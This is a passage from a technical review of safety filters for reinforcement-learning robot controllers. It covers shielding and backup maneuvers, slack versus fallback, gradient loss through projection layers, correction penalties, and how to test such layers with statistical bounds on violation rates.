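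The proof assumes that the system's motion is known and deterministic. Even in this test, Bastani computed the safe region from a polynomial approximation of the motion, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold, as he acknowledges. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a learned model and accepts states that are recoverable with high probability. Checking recoverability at every step takes up most of the training time.

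### When to switch, and to which maneuver

Model predictive shielding rejects a proposal if the backup controller could not take over one step later, even if it could take over after that. For example, a truck halfway across a railroad crossing cannot stop safely now but can once it has cleared the tracks. A method called gatekeeper handles such cases by searching for the longest time the policy can continue before the backup controller must take over. It still checks the whole trajectory, and it accepts every proposal that model predictive shielding accepts.

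*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the two with Backup CBF, which uses a quadratic program to keep the system in states from which the backup controller can recover immediately. In one simulation, a robot had to get down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway and faster than the robot repeatedly came through. The backup controller drove the robot into a pocket at the side. In another, a car followed a clear lane on a highway, and the backup maneuver was a change to another empty lane.

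| Method | Main controller kept, hallway | Reached the goal, hallway | Main controller kept, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

In the hallway, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never finished. On the highway, they triggered unnecessary lane changes, though all three cars reached the goal. With parallel computation, gatekeeper took 1.3 milliseconds per step in the hallway, the same as model predictive shielding.

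These averages come from only five trials per scenario. The results of gatekeeper also depend more on good predictions. In the hallway, its check could extend 22 seconds into the future, with up to 10 seconds under the main controller and 12 under the backup. The simulated obstacle moved predictably, but a person in a real hallway might not.

Safety also depends on the choice of backup maneuver. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a car that meets an obstacle near a patch of black ice. The friction coefficient of 0.25 limits braking to about 2.5 m/s², so a stop from 10 m/s takes 20 meters, twice as far as in the braking example. Every method with a single backup maneuver failed in at least 14% of the trials at that speed, though lane changes did better than braking alone for two of the methods. The paper's main method, which checks a library of maneuvers in parallel, never failed. One of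 its variants failed in 34% of the trials, so having several maneuvers isn't enough.

### Moving obstacles and passive safety

The last step of the induction adds an action that keeps the system in the terminal set, such as staying parked. If obstacles move, a parking place that is safe now may become unsafe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* explains that when the constraints change with time or with what the robot observes, the terminal set changes too, so the standard argument no longer applies. Recursive feasibility then requires an extra condition that links each terminal set to the next.

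*CIAO* (2020), a motion planner for predictable surroundings, assumes that obstacles will not later move into any space that is free at the end of the plan, so the robot can stay where it stops. *OA-MPC* (2022) handles obstacles that the robot cannot see yet by predicting every position they could reach. New observations can only shrink this region, so the old plan remains safe, except possibly in the state that the planner adds at the end.

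These conditions are hard to meet on an open floor. A person walking at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 15 meters after ten seconds and within 90 meters after a minute. A worst-case prediction eventually covers every place where the robot could stop, which leaves the terminal set empty.

Designers therefore often settle for passive safety, which *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines as never colliding while in motion. Something may still hit the robot while it is stationary. Every state of rest outside an obstacle then qualifies for the terminal set, and the induction holds again. Krasowski and colleagues note that such weaker definitions, which don't count unavoidable collisions caused by others, are common in practice.

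Passive safety allows a robot to stop in front of a moving truck. Suppose the truck drives at 20 m/s, its driver takes one second to react, and it brakes at 5 m/s². The truck travels 20 meters before braking and another 40 meters while braking, so it needs 60 meters to stop. If the robot stops 30 meters ahead of it, the truck hits the robot at 17 m/s, and the robot still counts as passively safe. The 2016 paper also considers passive friendly safety, under which the robot has to leave others enough room to avoid it. Guaranteeing this requires a lower bound on their braking power and an upper bound on their reaction time.

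### Measuring what the fallback costs

A robot that stops at every step never causes a collision, so a low collision rate alone is weak evidence that a safety layer works well. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) requires evaluations to report both the collision rate and how often the fallback runs. Its own fallback has four responses, in this order: stop, reverse to the last state that had a safe action, search again with more candidates, and call a human operator. As written, the system uses the first response that succeeds. But the paper assumes that a safe stop is always available, so the system would never try the other three. The order makes sense if the robot tries them after it has stopped.

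Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use a good set of measures for a filter that brakes when it rejects an action. They run 150 episodes and count how many end in contact with a wall or a block. For the 109 episodes with the start and goal on the same side of the block, they also count how many reach the goal, how many reach neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions, and how many involve braking at least once. These other counts would reveal a filter that avoids all contacts by always braking, since it would never reach the goal.

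The choice of fallback action can matter more than keeping the correction small. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares several responses for a robot that carries parts near battery terminals. With the same safety test and margin, retreating preserved much more task success than holding still. Two methods that changed the robot's command as little as possible left considerably more hazard and did not measurably improve task success, probably because the nearest safe action keeps the part close to the limit, while retreating moves it away. These results are evidence against using the smallest correction when the danger depends on distance.

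A safety layer can also switch to a fallback when a safe correction exists but is large. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) simulates a site that manages electricity and heat. The layer normally uses the projection, but switches to a simple rule-based controller if the correction would exceed a threshold. Early in training, switching raised performance from 86.1% to 92.4% of what an unconstrained learner achieved. An untrained policy proposes poor actions, and the safe action nearest to a poor one is often poor too.

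### Fallback or slack

If the assumptions behind a stored, verified plan still hold, following the plan is better than adding slack to the constraints, because the plan violates none of them. Slack is a reasonable alternative only to unverified fallbacks, such as emergency braking.

A small violation is preferable to an abrupt stop when the limit includes a margin, the system can recover quickly, and the stop would itself be dangerous. Suppose a car has to keep 20 meters behind the car ahead, and another car cuts in 18 meters ahead at the same speed. No action can restore the distance within one time step, so a strict layer finds no solution. If its fallback is full braking, the driver behind has to brake hard too. A layer with slack can allow the shortfall temporarily and brake at 1 m/s², which restores the gap in two seconds and lowers the speed by only 2 m/s, provided the other car keeps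 its speed.

In the running example, too, allowing slack in the constraints is better than stopping. With one shared slack variable, the chosen action violates no constraint by more than 0.058, while standing still violates both C2 and C3 by more than that.

A fallback is preferable when breaking the limit causes permanent damage or when an action's consequences appear beyond the layer's prediction horizon. In the braking example, slack in the one-step check has no effect until no action satisfies the check, and by then it is too late to stop. A stored braking plan prevents the collision.

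Slack works better in a problem that covers the whole plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimization problem for states where the predictive safety filter has no solution. Its constraints are soft, so it is always feasible. They prove that it steers the system back toward states where the original filter has a solution. The proof relies on tightened constraints and on a barrier function for the end of the plan. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* describes a simpler repair that puts a heavily penalized slack variable on the terminal constraint. This makes the problem feasible for the moment but does not ensure that the system can meet the terminal constraint again later.

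Planning with slack can also find maneuvers that a fixed fallback leaves out. If an obstacle appears 9 meters ahead of the vehicle, the vehicle still hits it at 3.2 m/s under full braking. A planner that relaxes the lane boundary constraint but not the obstacle constraint may find a way around it if the neighboring lane is free. A layer can therefore look for a new plan first, then follow the stored plan, then solve the problem with slack, and finally brake without a verified plan. The braking command must be ready at every step because it is the only one of these responses that needs neither a solver nor a stored plan.

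## Training behind the layer and testing it

A policy that trains behind a safety layer proposes an action but gets the result of the action the layer substitutes. The layer keeps the system safe during training, but it also hides some of the information the policy needs to improve, especially when several constraints bind at once.

### Different proposals with the same result

In the running example with C1 and C2, the layer turns the proposal (1, 0.5) into (0.2, 0.025). It returns the same action for about 28% of all proposals within the motor limits, including (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.9). The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward for all of them, so no amount of experience can show that one is better than another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

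Many training algorithms use a second network, the critic, which estimates the total future reward after an action. The slope of this estimate shows how the action should change, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to match. If the gradient has to pass back through the layer, the algorithm also multiplies it by the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the corrected action responds to small changes in the proposal. Gros and colleagues derive this matrix for projection. With linear constraints, it keeps only the directions that run along all the binding constraints:

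| Binding constraints | Part of a small change in the proposal that reaches the robot |
|---|---|
| None | All of it |
| C1 | The forward part |
| C2 | The part parallel to the slanted wall |
| C1 and C2 | None |

Each independent binding constraint removes one direction in which changing the proposed action changes the corrected action. With two such constraints, a robot arm with six joints has four directions left, while a robot with only two action components has none. If the boundary is curved, the corrected action also responds less in the remaining directions. For example, if the safe set is a disc of radius 1 and the proposal is 4 from its center, a small sideways change in the proposal moves the corrected action only a quarter as far.

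The policy uses the same parameters in every state, so it can still learn from other states when the gradient in one state is zero. But training stalls if the policy keeps returning to states where the constraints block every direction.

### Jumps, slack and fallback actions

Nonconvex safe sets also make training harder. In the pillar example, the layer changes every proposal between 0 and 0.5 to 0.5, and every proposal between −0.5 and 0 to −0.5. The gradient through the layer is therefore zero everywhere in the gap except at 0, where the corrected action jumps between −0.5 and 0.5. If the policy proposes 0.1 when going backward would bring more reward, the zero gradient won't move the proposal in that direction.

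Random exploration can reveal the better side. If the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to its proposal of 0.1, about 37% of the noisy proposals are negative and send the robot backward. With a standard deviation of 0.05, only 2.3% do. If the noise shrinks too early, the policy may therefore never learn to choose the better side.

The effect of slack on the gradient depends on the penalty. With a quadratic penalty of weight κ and one constraint whose slope has length 1, a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of any change in the proposal along the blocked direction gets through, which is 1% for κ = 99. With a linear penalty, the correction stops growing once the slack is positive, so further changes in the proposal can reach the robot in full. But when C1, C2 and C3 conflict and the linear penalty is high, the action stays at (0.2, 0.2) under small changes in the proposal.

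A fallback action, such as full braking or the next step of a stored plan, doesn't depend on the action the policy proposes, so the policy can only learn to avoid the states that trigger the fallback. Learning this requires a critic that accounts for what happens after the current step.

### Which action to store

After each step, the training algorithm stores a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to do this when the layer has changed the action. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.3 in the running example, and the designer charges 0.1 times the squared length of the correction:

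| Record | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | (1, 0.5) | 0.3 |
| Proposal with penalty | (1, 0.5) | 0.213 |
| Corrected action | (0.2, 0.025) | 0.3 |
| Both | One record for each action | 0.213 for the proposal, 0.3 for the corrected action |

The corrected action records what the robot did more accurately than the proposal does, provided that exploration noise is added before the correction. But only off-policy algorithms can train on it directly, because they can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms require actions produced by the current policy, along with the probability of each one. Projection moves many proposals onto the boundary, so the corrected actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. According to Markgraf and colleagues, Gros and colleagues solved this by combining the probability of the proposal with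 the estimated value of the corrected action, which gives an unbiased gradient.

If the critic trains only on corrected actions, no data supports its estimates for unsafe actions, and a policy that follows those estimates may drift toward actions whose predicted rewards don't exist. The algorithm must therefore correct each proposed action before the critic evaluates it, including the next action used to compute the critic's training target.

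Gros and colleagues describe a related error in Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action and picks the best. Projecting the best-rated action onto the safe set doesn't always give the best safe action. Suppose the learned cost is (a₁ − 1)² + 9(a₂ − 1)² and the constraint is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. The action with the lowest cost is (1, 1). Its projection, (0.5, 0.5), has a cost of 2.5, while the safe action (0.1, 0.9) has a cost of 0.9. Gros and colleagues recommend minimizing the learned cost directly over the safe set. Another remedy is to train the critic on proposed actions with the layer in place, so that its estimates include the effect of the correction.

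### Part of the environment or part of the policy

A designer can treat the safety layer as part of the environment. The learning algorithm then stores the actions the policy proposed and needs no changes, but the critic has to learn the layer's effect from data. Alternatively, the designer can make the layer the last step of the policy. The critic then evaluates the corrected actions, and the gradient passes back through the projection.

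Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same under both options if the safe action set is convex and never empty. For some algorithms, training is also identical. One example is Advantage Actor Critic (A2C), which samples actions from a learned distribution and uses a critic that rates only states. With the same starting parameters, both options produce the same update at every step. The proof doesn't cover more elaborate algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

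The options differ for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (TD3), whose policy outputs a single action and whose critic rates actions. If the layer is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives the same value to all proposals that lead to the same corrected action, so its slope is zero in the blocked directions. A real critic has errors that can leave enough slope for the policy to keep moving. If the layer is part of the policy, the layer's Jacobian removes those directions from the policy's gradient regardless of the critic's accuracy. In a small demonstration, a policy trained this way got stuck on a corner of the safe action set.

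Markgraf and colleagues test three remedies. When the layer is part of the environment, they subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared length of the correction. When the layer is part of the policy, they either add the same quantity to the training loss or train a second critic to predict total future penalties. The loss term can move a proposed action only as far as the boundary of the safe set, while the penalty critic can move it into the interior if that avoids later corrections.

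The experiments used TD3 on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a two-dimensional quadrotor, steering a point past three obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns over seven training runs, and values closer to zero are better. For the versions with a remedy, it gives the return for the best of four penalty weights.

| Version | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Energy |
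|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer in the environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Layer in the environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Layer in the policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Layer in the policy, loss term | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Layer in the policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the layer in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks. With a remedy, the policy version matched or beat the environment version, but the comparison favors it because its result is the best of eight settings (two remedies with four weights each), while the environment version's is the best of four. The energy results for the loss term are also identical to the last digit under TD3 and A2C, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

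The policy version also took 3.6 to 12 times as long to train, because the algorithm has to differentiate through an optimization problem. It makes sense to start with the layer in the environment and stored proposals. Moving the layer into the policy is worth trying if the policy is deterministic, the initial setup performs poorly and there is enough computing power for the extra training.

### Penalizing corrections

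In principle, a penalty on corrections doesn't lower the best achievable reward, because the policy could have proposed whatever action the layer returns without a penalty. But when the best action lies on the boundary, the policy has to propose it exactly to get the full benefit. A policy with random noise is penalized whenever the noise carries its proposal over a limit, so it learns to keep a distance from the boundary even then.

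Markgraf and colleagues found that training is sensitive to the penalty weight. With A2C, a weight of 0.1 improved the average return on the pendulum from −177 to −33. On the navigation task, where the best safe action is usually on the boundary, a weight of 1 lowered the average return from −19 to −50 and raised the number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100, even though the penalty is meant to reduce corrections. With TD3, a weight of 2 lowered the pendulum's return from −11.5 to −45.5, although the layer had hardly ever intervened without the penalty.

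Fewer corrections don't necessarily mean a better policy. On the energy task, a penalty weight of 1 under TD3 eliminated all 17 corrections per episode, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. A designer should therefore choose the weight that gives the highest reward, measured without the penalty, and include zero among the weights tested.

Penalizing each use of the fallback, or each unit of slack, discourages the policy from entering states where they are needed. Penalizing the length of the correction doesn't. If the fallback is full braking, the policy can avoid that penalty by proposing full braking itself, and it then has no reason to stay out of states where only full braking is left. In the pillar example, a penalty on the correction always pushes the proposal out of the gap toward the nearer side. With a weight of 1, the penalty rises to 0.25 in the middle of the gap, so it can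 keep the policy from crossing to a better side.

### Whether a layer limits the final policy

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a layer doesn't have to cost any reward in the long run. Their theorem relies on a perfect filter, which returns a safe action for every proposal and changes a proposal only if it is unsafe. An action counts as safe if it keeps the system in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. The theorem also assumes that

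- every training episode starts in this set,
- rewards are bounded, and the rules for motion and reward don't change over time,
- the filter's output depends only on the current state and the proposal.

Under these conditions, no training episode fails, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges behind the filter. If the resulting policy's reward is within ε of the best achievable behind the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's reward.

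Any policy behind the filter behaves like some safe policy, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy. The filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy still earns its full reward behind the filter. The maximum reward behind the filter therefore equals the maximum reward among safe policies.

This argument doesn't need the safe set to be convex or the correction to be small. A filter that replaces every unsafe proposal with the same safe action would also satisfy the theorem. The assumptions do exclude several of the methods covered so far:

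| Feature of the layer | Problem |
|---|---|
| Slack | The layer may return an unsafe action |
| Cautious margins or a convex subset | The layer changes some safe proposals, so the best policy may be out of reach |
| A stored plan or a remembered side | The output depends on earlier steps, unless the state includes this memory |
| A time limit for the solver | The output depends on the speed of the computer |

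The theorem concerns the best policy behind the filter and doesn't show that training will find it, so it is consistent with the stalled gradients that Markgraf and colleagues observed. When a neural network is trained to control a continuous system, there is usually no convergence proof that the theorem could extend to training with the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In one task, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars inside a square wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the wall. They trained five policies per method, for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

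One filter, like Bastani's model predictive shielding, uses simulation to check proposed actions, testing whether a learned backup policy could then bring the car to a safe stop. It had no violations on either task. The other filter uses a learned estimate of safety. It had some violations, but fewer than either an unfiltered learner or a standard method that limits the expected number of violations. Policies trained behind either filter got at least as much reward as the unfiltered learner, and those trained behind the simulation-based filter got clearly more on the circle task.

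The higher reward doesn't contradict the theorem, because the unfiltered learner evidently didn't find the best policy. On the circle task, fast driving often leads into the wall, and the filter kept the learner from wasting its experience there. But both filters switch to a backup action instead of projecting, so the experiment provides no evidence about the lost gradient directions. The obstacles also didn't move, and stopping was always safe.

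### Projection compared with replacement and masking

Krasowski and colleagues compared projection with replacement and masking on two tasks, a pendulum with one action component and a two-dimensional quadrotor with two. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3, Soft Actor-Critic, Deep Q-Network, and PPO in a continuous and a discrete version. All the methods used the same precomputed set of safe states. Replacement swapped an unsafe proposed action for a random safe one, and masking rescaled the range of continuous actions to fit inside the safe set.

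None of the three methods had any violations, while the unprotected algorithms still had some after converging. On the quadrotor, replacement got the highest average reward and intervened less often than projection. But this ranking comes from training on plain proposals, with which projection did much worse than replacement. Both methods intervened least when training included a fixed penalty for each intervention, and they then got more reward than the average unprotected algorithm. Storing corrected actions helped projection and hurt replacement, perhaps because a random replacement is usually further than a projected action from anything the policy would have chosen.

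Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the constraints already exist in a suitable form, partly because of two practical problems. First, small numerical errors made the projection infeasible even though a safe action existed in theory, so the layer needed a previous solution or a backup controller. Second, a projected action lies on the boundary of the safe action set, which often leaves a smaller set for the next step. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, the set may be very small. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the boundary, with a learned margin.

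Krasowski and colleagues argue that the results probably carry over to real systems, because designers often verify complex machines with simple models plus a disturbance. That argument is reasonable for the safety guarantee but not for the ranking of the methods. The safe actions in both tasks satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so they form one convex region, which by construction is never empty. The tasks therefore don't test how projection compares with replacement when the corrected action jumps between regions or when constraints conflict. Krasowski and colleagues call for more complex benchmarks before anyone draws stronger conclusions.

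The experiments by Markgraf and colleagues have the same limitation, since even their navigation task uses a convex set of safe actions at each step. The loss of gradient directions follows from geometry, so it also occurs at the corners of a nonconvex set. It is less certain that penalties would still help with nonconvex sets, because penalizing the correction can keep the policy on the wrong side of an obstacle.

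### Where the system gets stuck

A safe robot can still get stuck at the edge of an obstacle. Suppose it drives straight toward a goal on the other side. At the edge, the barrier constraint keeps it from moving any closer to the obstacle. If the edge is at a right angle to the robot's path, the robot has no sideways motion left, so it stops. Control theorists call this resting point an undesired equilibrium.

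Whether the robot stays at rest at the obstacle's edge depends on the edge's shape. If something pushes the robot slightly to one side, it slides around the obstacle when the edge's radius of curvature is smaller than the distance to the goal, and slides back when the radius is larger.

A goal behind a round pillar is always farther away than the pillar's radius, so the robot gets free. An elliptical obstacle 4 meters wide and 1 meter deep has a radius of curvature of 8 meters in the middle of its long side, so a robot there is stuck if the goal is 4 meters away but not if it is 10 meters away. A long flat wall always traps the robot.

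Corners are worse because two constraints can hold the robot in place for a range of proposals. Small changes in the proposal then have no effect, so noise rarely frees the robot and the gradient through the layer is zero. A critic that accounts for future reward can still help, since it can learn low values for states near the corner and steer the policy away before the robot gets stuck.

Oh and colleagues mention a related problem from earlier work, in which a policy that does not account for its filter keeps proposing unsafe actions and the system oscillates between the policy and the override. Training with the filter in place discourages this because the oscillation lowers the reward.

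### A test procedure

Episodes that start in open space mostly test the policy, because the layer has little to do. A useful test starts where the layer is most likely to fail:

| Starting state | How to construct it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | Two constraints where correcting one makes the other worse, such as C1 and C2 | Corrections that handle only one constraint |
| Narrow gap | A passage slightly wider than the robot plus its safety margins | False conflicts and repeated switching between sides |
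| Nearly unrecoverable state | The vehicle at 10 m/s, 10.1 meters from an obstacle | Checks that look too few steps ahead |
| Unrecoverable state | The same vehicle at 9.9 meters | A missing conflict report or a poor fallback |

For more complex systems, the tester can find states near the limit of feasibility by drawing many states at random, computing the margin for each with the feasibility test's linear program, and keeping those where it is close to zero. Some tests should start in states where the policy's proposed action is almost equally far from two safe regions, so that small sensor errors can change which region the layer chooses.

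During each episode, the test program should log six quantities at every time step:

| Quantity | How to use it |
|---|---|
| Number of binding constraints | If it never exceeds one, the test provides no evidence about joint correction |
| Infeasible steps | Rerun the feasibility test to separate real conflicts from solver failures |
| Slack for each constraint | Report the largest value and the duration, since a total can hide a serious violation |
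| Fallback use | Record which fallback ran, for how long, and whether the system recovered |
| Solve time | Report the longest time and the number of missed deadlines |
| Progress toward the goal | Flag states where the system stops although the policy still proposes to move |

A simple rule can detect resting points. For example, the program can flag a robot that has not reached its goal and moves less than 5 centimeters in five seconds while the policy proposes a speed above 0.1 m/s. The tester then repeats the run with a small sideways push. If the robot returns to the same place, the resting point is stable, and the policy or the planner has to change.

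The program should measure violations on the system itself or in the most accurate simulator available, not with the layer's own model. Logging both the predicted and measured values shows whether the model or the correction caused a violation.

It also helps to repeat the test in simulation with the layer switched off, as Cesareo and colleagues did with CALOS, and again with a simpler layer, such as the closed form or immediate braking. If the policy is just as safe without the layer, the starting states were probably too easy. If the policy reaches the goal as often with immediate braking, the more complicated correction isn't worth the added complexity.

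Even a test without violations leaves some uncertainty. The calculation for random sampling applies here too. Setting (1 − q)ᴺ equal to 5%, where N is the number of independent episodes, gives a 95% upper bound on q, the chance of a violation per episode:

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound per episode |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One violation in 200 episodes raises the upper bound on the violation rate from 1.5% to 2.35%. The bound applies only to the mix of starting states in the test. If the test has 50 episodes from each of four types of starting state, the bound for any one type is 5.8%, even with no violations. Time steps within an episode don't count as independent trials, because a robot that is safe at one step is usually safe at the next.

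The bound also does not cover other policies from the same training procedure. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies that fail in different places, so a claim about the procedure requires testing several trained policies and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Any retraining, or any change to the constraints, the solver or its time limit, requires a new test.
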